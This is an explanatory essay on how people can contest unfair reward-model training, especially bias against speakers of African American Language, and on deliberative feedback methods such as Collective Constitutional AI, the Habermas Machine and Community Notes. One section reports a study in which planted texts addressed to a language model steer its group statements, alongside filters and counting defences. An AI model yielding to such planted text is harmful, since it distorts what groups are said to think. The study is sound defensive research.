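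Switching to another chatbot, as a company might suggest to Ruth, works only for faults that users can see and that competitors' products don't share. The open reward models that Mire and colleagues tested all shared this one, so a rival's product may have it too. A job applicant also can't choose which model the employer uses.

### What a fair review would require

Abiri treats legitimacy as a belief among the people subject to some power that those who hold it are using it rightfully. An accurate system can lack legitimacy if people do not know who made its rules or how to challenge them. To make challenges credible, Abiri proposes several conditions, which would apply to Ruth's complaint roughly as follows:

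| Condition | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Notice | The company explains in plain language that people can challenge the model's training, and what evidence to send |
| An impartial second look | Someone outside the team that trained the reward model runs her 50 pairs, and she can appeal to an outside body |
| Deadlines | The company publishes a short time limit, and silence does not count as a refusal |
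| Access to records | The reviewer can see the scores, votes and instructions, even if Ruth cannot |
| Reasons | A letter tells her what the test found and which published rule the reviewer applied |
| Remedy | If she is right, the company corrects the fault and not only the answers she complained about |
| Public register | Anyone can look up the complaint, the outcome and any change to the rules |

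Abiri supports these conditions partly with psychological research by Tom Tyler, which found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they have had a say and received a clear explanation from someone who seemed neutral and respectful.

However, people may accept a review process that does not work. Abiri also cites a study in China which found that the outward forms of law made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. A company could likewise gain trust with a polite appeals process that never changes anything. Abiri recognises this danger and insists that the company must not control which cases the reviewers can hear. The public register is especially useful here because it would show how often complaints led to changes.

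The condition on access already allows for concerns companies may have about reviewers seeing trade secrets, since the reviewer can examine the records in confidence and publish only the findings. European law has taken a similar approach to automated decisions. In the Dun & Bradstreet case of 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person affected may see.

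An open complaints process could also attract organised campaigns, so it matters how duplicates are handled. Under CoVal's scoring formula, if 1,000 people rate the same criterion 10, it contributes about 56 points (10 × 5.6). If each of them writes a separate version and rates it 10, the versions contribute 10,000 points in total. CoVal avoided this problem by recruiting its participants, which a process open to everyone could not do. A review can handle duplicates better than a poll because it can group identical complaints, such as a thousand copies of Ruth's, and judge them once, on the evidence.

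Most affected people will not have Ruth's patience. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that people who are not annotators can still have a legitimate interest in who labels the data and how. They suggest that advocacy groups, other civil society organisations or regulators could represent the public when a decision requires technical knowledge. An association of AAL speakers, for example, could collect examples from many users and pay for a proper test. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's views. Bachmann and colleagues want that decision to be democratic too, for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice.

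### What evidence would be enough

A reviewer also needs a standard for deciding whether Ruth is right. Freiesleben and colleagues asked what evidence should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They show that common explanation methods are weak for this purpose. One method finds a small change that would have altered the outcome. If two nearly identical loan applicants get different results, one result is probably wrong, but the comparison does not show which one.

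This weakness matters less for a complaint about a whole model. If two prompts mean the same thing, but the reward model ranks the same two answers in opposite orders depending on whether the prompt is in AAL, one of the rankings must be wrong. Someone contesting a single decision has to show which one, but Ruth only has to show that such errors are common and usually count against AAL.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence, all adaptable to reward models. One is to train several equally good models and check whether their results match. Suppose six out of ten reward models score answer A higher and four score answer B higher. Whichever answer is better, at least four of the ten are wrong, so the company has little reason to trust the model it happened to pick. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all ten could have learned the same bias from the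 same votes.

Incorrect information about the person is another ground for reversal. To find out whether an error changed the result, people need to try a limited number of alternative inputs. Ruth needs the same access to compare scores for her paired questions. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such access could expose company information, but argue that without it the right to contest means little. A cap on the number of queries would reduce the risk, and 50 pairs would be of very little help in copying a reward model.

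The last kind is relevant evidence that the system did not consider. For example, an AAL speaker could explain that "he be working" means he works regularly. If the annotators had read it as a mistake for "he is working", the explanation would be a reason to review their judgements.

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside complaints that the data reflect social bias, so their framework does not settle Ruth's case. A reward model could predict its annotators' choices perfectly and still be unfair to AAL speakers because the annotators were. The company would then have to judge the model's scores by a standard other than those choices, such as the promise of fairness in its Model Spec.

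### Choosing a remedy

If the reviewer agrees with Ruth, the right remedy depends on where the fault lies.

| Remedy | When it helps | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling: people who know the dialect judge the disputed pairs again | Annotators misunderstood AAL | A reward model that learned from the old labels |
| Reweighting: existing comparisons in AAL count for more | The labels are sound, but there are too few of them | Any mistakes in those labels, which now count for more |
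| Retraining the reward model | The labels or weights have changed, or the base model's leanings survived | A chatbot that learned from the old scores |
| Retraining the chatbot | The scores are now sound | Possibly, habits from the base model or from reused model-written data |
| Changing the written rules | The rules are silent or ambiguous about dialect | The existing model, until training catches up |

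The company should have AAL speakers check a sample of the labels before it changes any weights. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comparisons have prompts in AAL, and the company makes each of them count five times. Their share of the total weight rises from 2% to about 9%, but there are still only 200 judgements, and each careless one now does five times the damage. If most of the annotators misread AAL, reweighting would make the reward model worse.

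A company that relabels its data must decide whose judgement should replace the old labels. AAL speakers are the best judges of what a question in AAL means, but they may disagree about whether a chatbot should reply in AAL or in mainstream English. The company would then have to pool their votes as well.

Correcting the scores alone would not help current users, because the chatbot has already learned from the old scores. The strongest practical objection to retraining is cost, and it would be unreasonable to retrain a large model for every successful complaint. The company could instead correct the reward model promptly, use the corrected version to train its next chatbot, and give a date in the public register. Meanwhile, it could instruct the current chatbot not to treat dialect as a sign of error, which is quick but may not work reliably. The company should also check models already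 in training, since OpenAI's goblin habit survived in GPT-5.5 because that model was already being trained.

Changing the Model Spec's wording is the easiest remedy, but by itself it would do little for Ruth, because the document already calls for fairness. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec, and has released test scenarios that check whether its models follow it. Adding paired questions in AAL and mainstream English to those tests would make it possible to measure whether the models meet the general promise of fairness, and to check each new model for the same fault. AAL speakers should write the questions, and the company should keep some of them out of training so that a model can't pass just because it was trained on them.

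## How deliberative feedback protocols work

If speakers of African American Language (AAL) disagree about whether a chatbot should reply in AAL, a company can count their votes, or it can have them discuss the question first. One person might say that an AAL reply from a machine feels like mockery. Another might point out that many users want help with job applications, which usually call for mainstream English. After hearing this, some may change their minds, or the group may think of a new option, such as letting each user choose.

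Deliberative feedback is feedback people give after exchanging reasons or considering others' views. Compared with a quick vote, a deliberative protocol can record why people chose as they did, give them information they lacked and let them change their minds. People who had no real view beforehand may also form one.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes a version of the idea that predates chatbots, the deliberative poll. James Fishkin introduced it because ordinary polls collect quick opinions from people who may know little about the question. Organisers poll a representative sample, give participants information and time to discuss it in small groups, and then poll them again. The second poll estimates what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity. People who took no part have not had that opportunity, so they may not recognise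 the result as their own view.

### Discussion between annotators

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) tested discussion among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one task, workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The task's rules are tricky. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official does not count as living in the city. Workers first answered every question alone. The system then paired workers who had given different answers, and they argued by text chat. Either could change their answer or end the chat without agreement.

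Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 people who discussed their answers, and by 6.8 points among 12 others who only read an argument for the opposite answer. In a harder word game with seven to ten options per question, 12 people's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion, although this test had no comparison group. Chen and colleagues also read the chats to find out why people had changed their answers. In the sentence task, 79% of changes happened because an argument had convinced the person, and most of the others happened because the person had learned a rule they had misunderstood.

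Both tasks had right answers, so the researchers could tell whether persuasion had helped. The necklace question has no right answer, so if one annotator persuades another to prefer the long answer, nobody can say that accuracy has improved. The company also loses a dissenting vote unless it keeps the annotators' original votes.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used discussion to improve the instructions instead. Annotators rated the toxicity of online comments by giving a range of acceptable ratings rather than one number. A wide range suggests that the annotator found the comment ambiguous, while ranges that barely overlap suggest that annotators disagree. If one annotator accepts 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale and another accepts 30 to 70, the second range covers half of the first. A randomly placed range as wide as the second would cover about 40% of the first, so the two annotators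 agree slightly more than they would by chance.

For ambiguous comments, organisers add context, such as the message being replied to. When a comment is disputed, two or three people discuss it online and write a guideline for similar cases. One group decided that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. New annotators then receive the guidelines as part of their instructions.

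Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 comments and on 50 pairs of words that people rated for similarity. On the most disputed tenth of each set, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the comments and 22.2% for the words. A tenth is only five items, and items chosen for extreme disagreement tend to show less disagreement when a new group rates them, whatever the instructions. This probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, because a group that saw extra context but no guidelines showed no significant fall in disagreement on the same items. Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly.

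A company could add such guidelines to the instructions given to annotators whose comparisons train a reward model. Agreement might then rise simply because the annotators were following a rule that two or three people had written. But critics could at least read the rule and object to it. For example, someone who thinks an attack on a welfare policy can demean the people who depend on it could challenge the guideline about policies.

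### Reflection with a language model

People can also examine their views without another person present. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people to define "respectful" behaviour in a simple simulated orchard, where a character could pick apples in its own section or enter someone else's. The procedure had five steps:

1. The participant looked at a varied set of examples and explained whether the character had behaved respectfully in each.
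2. A language model, GPT-3.5, guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant responded to these suggestions and could revise their view.
4. The system asked about a further example, the one on which its own prediction was least certain.
5. The language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples by that participant's standard.

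The result is a reward model for one person that works from a written conversation instead of a large set of comparisons. It predicted participants' judgements with 68% accuracy, averaged over respectful and disrespectful examples, compared with 59% for a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone. The dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, with a wide margin of error (4 to 27 points).

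Part of these gains may come from participants judging the test examples after the dialogue. If the dialogue changed their views, the simpler version had to predict the new views without access to the conversation.

Quick labels also did better in the car study. A small conventional model trained on 30 of a participant's own labels reached 79%. Participants spent about 18 minutes on the dialogue and 12 minutes labelling 50 cases, so 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes. In the orchard study, where people's ideas of respect differed more, the conventional model reached only 59%. Reflection therefore seems most useful when a value is personal and hard to define. Blair and colleagues recruited all the participants at one university and have not yet tested the method on training a chatbot.

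### Rules written by the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked people for general rules instead of judgements about particular answers. The project, run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

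Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 before adding any, and together they cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a written principle cannot give a model the means to do so.

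Polis divided the participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement. Nearly 80% of all participants are in favour, but the score is only 0.475. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 81% of the smaller one scores 0.729. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would pass. The organisers chose this cut-off for practical rather than democratic reasons. It gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which made training less risky and comparison easier.

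*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares protects a minority only if it is large and distinctive enough to form its own group on Polis. If AAL speakers made up 2% of each group and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.96.

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". They then used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The model produces pairs of responses, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human comparisons in teaching the model to avoid harm. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

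About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two models did equally well in mathematics and language. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models' ratings were 22 points apart, equivalent to about a 53–47 split between raters, but the paper calls this scale "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model did better.

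Participants read and voted on each other's statements but did not discuss them. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce more considered views. They also note that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### Principles drawn from people's reasons

Another approach infers the rules from feedback that people have already given. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from annotators' comparisons. A language model proposes principles that could explain their choices, and the method looks for a short list of principles from which it can reconstruct them.

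*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how choices alone can mislead. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase this in English, and a longer one asks what the two strange words mean. The annotator chose the longer response and explained in writing that the first sounded snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, a program might conclude that the annotator likes detail.

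Bell and colleagues had a language model turn annotators' written reasons into general principles. Their program grouped similar principles, summarised each group and kept the summaries that best predicted the annotators' choices. They combined five of these summaries with five principles from the PRISM survey, in which people had described in general terms how AI should behave.

They showed 51 people this list beside one made by the older method, and 41 preferred the new list for their own use. Another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time and gave them similar scores. Their average personal agreement on a five-point scale was 4.4 for the new principles and 4.6 for the old ones, which was not a significant difference. The clearest gap was on fairness, where the old principles scored higher.

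Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. A principle about clear writing looks fine by itself, but a list of such principles looks inadequate if it omits safety. This explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment cannot show that annotators' reasons made the new list better. People who preferred the new list often mentioned safety, ethics or fairness. Those subjects came up far more in the PRISM survey, which the older method did not use, than in the annotators' reasons. Fairness, for instance, appeared in 11.5% of the survey answers and 0.7% of the reasons.

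The researchers also used each list to train a version of Mistral-7B, a small open language model. They gave both models 100 hostile prompts and classified the responses themselves. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the responses from the model trained on the new list and 37% of those from the other. They present the new list only as a candidate that the people concerned should discuss and ratify, since those people had never seen the finished principles.

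*Democratic ICAI*, a 2026 workshop paper, adds a debate about the reasons behind each comparison. The debaters are simulated personas, so the debate gives affected people no additional say.

Even a list of principles that everyone has ratified does not determine what a model should do when the principles conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same principles to pairs of answers in two ways: a language model read the whole list and picked an answer, or a program counted how many principles favoured each answer. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Better-written principles raised agreement to 78%.

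For the necklace question, "be concise" and "be direct" might favour the short answer, while "be thorough" might favour the long one. Counting the principles on each side would select the short answer, but a language model might give thoroughness more weight. Someone who contests a constitution therefore needs to know how the company applies its principles as well as what they are.

### Group statements

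*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 5,734 people in the United Kingdom for experiments on subjects such as immigration and universal childcare. Participants wrote down their opinions, and the AI combined these into group statements, which participants then ranked and criticised. The AI revised the statements, and a final ranking determined the winner.

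The system also holds an election based on predicted preferences before participants see any statements. According to *Habermas Machine*, a set of notes published online, a large language model writes many candidate statements. A smaller model, called a personalised reward model, then uses each participant's written opinion to predict how strongly that person would endorse each statement. The system converts the predictions into one ranking per person and combines the rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method.

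The Schulze method starts from head-to-head majorities, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops the weakest one. Suppose the system predicts that 55% of a group prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. The method drops A's win over B, which leaves B unbeaten.

Although this procedure is meant to do more than count votes, it still uses a reward model and a voting rule, so familiar objections to both apply. Like the Copeland rule, the Schulze method can pick a statement that a narrow majority likes best and everyone else likes least. Participants can reduce this risk by criticising the chosen statement, but they can't criticise candidates that the system has discarded. If the personalised reward model predicted rankings poorly from opinions written in AAL, for example, the group might never see the statement that AAL speakers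 would have liked best. A challenger should ask to compare the predicted rankings with people's actual rankings, including for some of the discarded statements.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people much more time. Organisers select members at random, usually so that the assembly resembles the population in characteristics such as gender, education and region (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, *From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). Members learn about the subject, discuss it at length and write joint recommendations for policymakers. Ireland has used such bodies to consider same-sex marriage and abortion.

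Kyi and colleagues propose assemblies that would decide for everyone affected whether companies may use people's data, and on what conditions. One of their two scenarios concerns data for training generative AI. They present the assemblies as a future design and have not tried them.

An assembly could decide who should judge pairs of answers, or whether a reward model should keep minority votes, but it could not judge hundreds of thousands of pairs itself. Its recommendations would affect training only if the company acted on them. Random selection can also miss small groups. If 2% of a population speak AAL, an assembly of 100 people drawn at random has a 13% chance of including no AAL speakers. Organisers can reserve seats for small groups, but somebody has to decide which groups get them.

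### Which protocols have trained a model

| Protocol | Contact between participants | What could enter training | What researchers have done with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Live chat in pairs | Revised labels | Measured workers' accuracy |
| Judgment Sieve | Live chat in groups of two or three | Guidelines for annotators | Tested the guidelines on new annotators |
| Reflective dialogue (Blair and colleagues) | None | A reward model for each person | Tested its predictions |
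| Collective Constitutional AI | Votes on each other's statements | A constitution | Trained a chatbot |
| Principles from reasons (Bell and colleagues) | None | A constitution | Trained a small language model |
| Habermas Machine | Criticism of shared statements | Group statements | Trained the mediator itself |
| Citizens' assembly on training data | Long discussions | Conditions for using data | Proposed it |

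Participants never talked to each other in the two projects that trained a language model to follow the protocol's result. OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec, which led the company to change that document, involved no discussion either. Protocols with live discussion have produced better labels and new guidelines, but their effect on a chatbot is still unknown.

### Whether discussion makes feedback more legitimate

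Anthropic wrote in its policy summary *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that public input increases representation, accountability and transparency. The experiment supports the claims about representation and transparency, because its sample of 1,002 adults represents Americans better than a team of developers does, and outsiders can inspect the published votes. It does not support the claim about accountability, because participants had no right to an explanation if the model ignored their principles.

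Supporters of deliberation often cite evidence that people change their minds. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that participants often updated their views and moved towards a shared position, and that they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. In the orchard study, seven of the 21 participants broadened their idea of respect after seeing examples that challenged it.

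A discussion can be good, however, without changing anyone's mind. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant suggested messages to one person in a divisive political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their positions on policy stayed the same.

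Annotators may also change their minds simply to go along with the majority, so a change of mind doesn't prove that the reasons were good. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the long necklace answer, and a company puts them into random groups of five. If every group adopts its initial majority view without anyone offering a new argument, about 68% of annotators will end up favouring the long answer, and its lead in a Bradley–Terry reward model will rise from 0.41 to 0.77.

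To detect social pressure, a company could collect private votes before and after the discussion, as deliberative polls do, and ask people why they changed. If nearly all the changes favour the side that was ahead in each group, social pressure is a likely cause, though the majority may also have had better arguments. The rules for ending a discussion also matter. Cicero let people leave without agreeing, whereas Judgment Sieve kept everyone until someone had proposed a guideline, so people may have proposed some guidelines just to finish.

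Participants in large online discussions also often contribute unevenly, according to *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*. If one confident speaker wins over each group of five, 100 participants supply only 20 independent opinions. The Habermas Machine reduces this problem by collecting each person's opinion in writing first, but participants then respond to a machine's text more than to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

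The organisers' influence is harder to notice, because it affects every group in the same way. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams, found that the project rested on several shared but rarely stated assumptions, and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. In medicine, *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* recommends letting participants question how researchers have framed the problem. For example, AAL speakers invited to discuss whether a chatbot should reply in AAL might say that the more urgent problem is how badly it understands their questions, and a protocol that accepts only answers to the organisers'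 question would not record that objection.

Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI-generated summaries of public opinion to make binding decisions. They argue that a group has no single, pre-existing will for a program to discover, and that such summaries should help people understand each other and reconsider their own views. This is a good reason not to use a group statement directly in training, but a company could use the same argument to ignore any statement it disliked. The company could avoid both problems by publishing the statement, giving reasons for whatever it rejected, and letting participants reply before training began.

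The trained model also affects people who were not in the discussion. The 51 people who compared Bell and colleagues' lists were outsiders in this sense, but programs had written both lists, and neither came from a discussion. A more direct test would be to train one model on quick votes and another on votes cast after discussion, tell outsiders how each was made, and ask those who disagree with a model's behaviour whether they still accept it as fair.

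## Whether deliberation works at scale

Companies train reward models on very large numbers of comparisons, and a discussion takes much longer than a quick vote. The table below is an illustration that values people's time at $15 an hour.

| Task | Person-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person judges each of 100,000 comparisons, at one minute each | 1,667 | $25,000 |
| Five people discuss each of the 100,000 comparisons for 20 minutes | 166,667 | $2.5 million |
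| Five people discuss each of 100 general principles for 20 minutes | 167 | $2,500 |

Discussing every comparison takes 100 times as long as judging it alone. A large AI company could afford the $2.5 million, but 167,000 hours is more than 90 years of full-time work. The company would also have to repeat much of that work as new models gave new kinds of answers.

Discussing principles takes little human effort because a model applies them to individual cases. People might agree that a chatbot should be thorough when the subject deserves it, but the model would decide whether necklaces, or any other subject, deserve it. If two ways of applying the same principles agreed only 73% of the time, as in Clifford and colleagues' tests, choosing one over the other would change 27,000 of the 100,000 labels.

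A company could also have people discuss 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons, chosen at random, which would take as long as quick votes on all of them. The company would learn how often discussion changes the outcome, to within about three percentage points, but the other 99,000 labels would still come from quick votes.

A company may want more participants, judgements on more questions, or more frequent revisions. Progress on one doesn't necessarily help with the others. If ten thousand people discussed whether a chatbot should reply in African American Language (AAL), they would settle one question, perhaps only until the next model.

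### Filling in missing votes

In large consultations on sites such as Polis, nobody has time to vote on every proposal. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues studied 14 such consultations in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026). In the largest, on the future of Europe, 54,421 people voted on 4,366 proposals. The average participant cast about 16 votes, so more than 99.6% of possible votes were missing. Organisers often have a program predict the missing votes before they look for consensus or groups of like-minded people.

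A program can predict most votes correctly and still get the overall level of support wrong. Suppose 80% of people support a proposal. A program that predicts support from everybody would be right about 80% of people, but would show unanimous support. A program that is right about 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents would show 68% support.

Lequeu and colleagues hid some of the real votes and tested several prediction methods on them. For each proposal, they used the votes cast to calculate a plausible range for its true approval rate. If the predictions were sound, the approval rates of about 95% of proposals should have stayed within these ranges. No method exceeded 95% in any consultation, and accuracy on individual votes explained only 5% of the variation in the methods' results on this test. The methods also largely failed to preserve the groups of people who voted alike. On a scale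 where 100 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the best method averaged 23.

For each proposal, they also found the social or political group whose approval the predictions had distorted most. Even with the best method, that group's approval was wrong by 22 percentage points on average. This figure probably overstates the problem. In two of the three consultations it comes from, the average proposal had only about six votes, so one wrong prediction could greatly change a group's apparent approval.

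More votes from each participant made the predictions more accurate and distorted group approval less. They had little effect on overall approval rates or on whether like-minded groups survived, so collecting somewhat more data may not be enough. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that predicted votes can supplement a well-designed consultation but cannot replace participation.

A reward model also fills in missing votes, because it predicts preferences between answers that nobody has compared. Developers usually test how often it picks the preferred answer, but that kind of accuracy proved uninformative here. They could also hold back comparisons with many votes and check whether the model's scores reproduce the size of each majority and the differences between groups.

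### Summaries of many opinions

Organisers can let people write freely and have a language model summarise their responses. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this on ten questions, with 300 Americans writing an opinion on each. Five language models produced 750 summaries from different numbers of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion and on other qualities. These raters had not written any of the summarised opinions, so they were much like members of the public reading a report on a deliberation they had not attended.

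The researchers used these ratings to train a smaller model as a judge and had it score summaries by 18 language models. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. A company that collected 10,000 opinions might therefore get a summary no more representative than one based on 100.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries represented people who believed they were in the minority less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on the question about tariffs, or about 0.6 of a point on the raters' five-point scale, and about 0.02 on the question about how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups showed almost no gap.

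A program that searched for unusual opinions found similar gaps, but mostly for different people. One person used AI to help ferment kombucha, which is rare, but did not feel part of a minority. Others felt isolated even though many people had written much the same thing. A company that protects only people with unusual opinions, or only people who feel like a minority, could easily miss the other group.

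The gaps are less certain than the human ratings because they come from the judge model. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.48, and it could be worse at recognising unusual opinions even when a summary includes them. The best ordinary language model reached only about 0.20 as a judge. A company that wants to know whether a summary represents AAL speakers should therefore ask them rather than rely on a judge model.

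### Group statements under manipulation

The Habermas Machine writes a statement for the group to endorse, which goes further than a summary. Anyone who contributes text can try to steer the result by addressing the AI instead of the other participants. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this with opinions from the Habermas Machine's British experiment. In each test, a text designed to steer the AI replaced one participant's opinion before a language model wrote the group statement.

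Statements were easiest to shift when opinion was evenly balanced. When the planted text favoured a policy, 79% of statements that had been ambiguous ended up supporting it, compared with 58% of those that had opposed it. This is a serious weakness because deliberation is most useful on divided questions.

Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one at a time to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defences in place | Statements with the wrong overall stance |
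|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A filter that deletes suspicious texts | 47.7% |
| The filter, with each opinion reduced to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Both, with the model trained to count the stances before writing | 20.2% |

The filter caught more than 99% of the planted texts and deleted no genuine opinions. Most of the remaining failures therefore had another cause, probably that ordinary language models are poor at working out what the majority thinks. Training the model to count brought the biggest improvement. By then the system was applying majority rule and writing up the result, so someone who objects to majority rule could object to the statement on the same grounds.

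The defences also changed the stance of about 15% of statements even when nobody was trying to manipulate the result, though some of these changes may have corrected the original model's mistakes. People who know how a filter works can also design texts to get past it.

All the models tested were fairly small, and they wrote only a first statement from the opinions. In the full Habermas Machine procedure, participants rank and criticise the drafts, so a group of five would probably notice a statement that contradicted most of its members. Such a statement is harder to notice among 10,000 people, because no participant knows what the others wrote.

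### Simulated participants

A company could simulate people instead of having them deliberate. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the 2022 presidential election and used them to predict choices the same people had not yet made. The predictions were right 70–77% of the time, and were more accurate for younger, liberal and university-educated people. When fewer than 30% of participants had been sampled, adding predicted choices gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

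Predicting how people will react to a group statement appears to be harder. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five other statements on the subject. A language model predicted each person's ratings better when it read more of what that person had written, but the correlation was fairly low even with the whole text.

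Gudiño-Rosero also simulated discussions among Swiss members of parliament, using their legislative records. For most parties and proposals, the resulting statement reflected more of the party's internal factions than its press release did. However, the simulated politicians made this judgment themselves. Their ratings of press releases had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings based on the real politicians' speeches for the Social Democrats, but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. A simulated assembly could therefore represent some parties badly even if every party had the right number of seats.

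Even a perfect simulation would lack authority. In Coyne's terms, simulated judgements can be evidence about what a community thinks, but authority depends on who makes a choice. If a model predicts that Ruth, the AAL speaker in the earlier example, would accept replies in mainstream English, the company has learned something about her probable view, but she has not agreed to anything. She also had no chance to raise a point missing from her past answers.

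Simulation could still help a company decide which questions real people should deliberate on. The company might put 1,000 questions to simulated participants and send the 100 most divisive to a real assembly. It should also send some questions chosen at random, because a simulation that misrepresents AAL speakers will not identify the questions on which they disagree with everyone else.

### Requiring agreement across groups

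Another approach keeps quick votes but gives more credit to agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the system:

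predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous rater u is, and f_u · f_n is the part of a rating that comes from the rater's viewpoint matching the note's slant. The remaining part, i_n, is the note's own score. The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and X shows the note to everyone if i_n is high enough.

Suppose 90 raters lean left and 10 lean right. The left-leaning raters all find note A helpful, which counts as 1, while the right-leaning raters give it 0.2 on average. Both groups give note B an average of 0.7. A simple average puts A ahead, 0.92 to 0.70. The formula treats the gap between the groups as the result of A's slant, so in effect it scores A at the midpoint of their two averages, 0.6, and B wins. (This assumes the two groups are equally far from the centre, and ignores a penalty on large values.)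 *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, used this method and a simpler one that ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. The simpler method would give A a score of 0.2.

The result depends on which division the program looks for. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's system places each rater on a single scale that runs mostly from left to right. A note can pass if both left and right like it, even if most AAL speakers on each side object.

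Li, De and colleagues proposed using these ratings to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a note, calculate the note's likely score from those predictions, and use that score as the reward. They warned that a model trained this way might settle on a bland style that offends nobody, or learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong.

X has since trained a version of its Grok model on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The model is part of an automated writer that produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those shown to the public. Human raters still decided which notes to show. The percentages cover the whole system, which also uses an ordinary Grok model and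 several filters, so they do not measure how much the training contributed.

Raters' time is scarce, so the system saves it by predicting their decisions. It avoids posts that seem unlikely to get a successful note, and can delete a note after only three ratings if another model predicts with high confidence that it will fail. As a result, the writer used only 22% of all ratings. But when a note is deleted this early, the first few raters have a great deal of influence, and people who would have disagreed with them never see the note.

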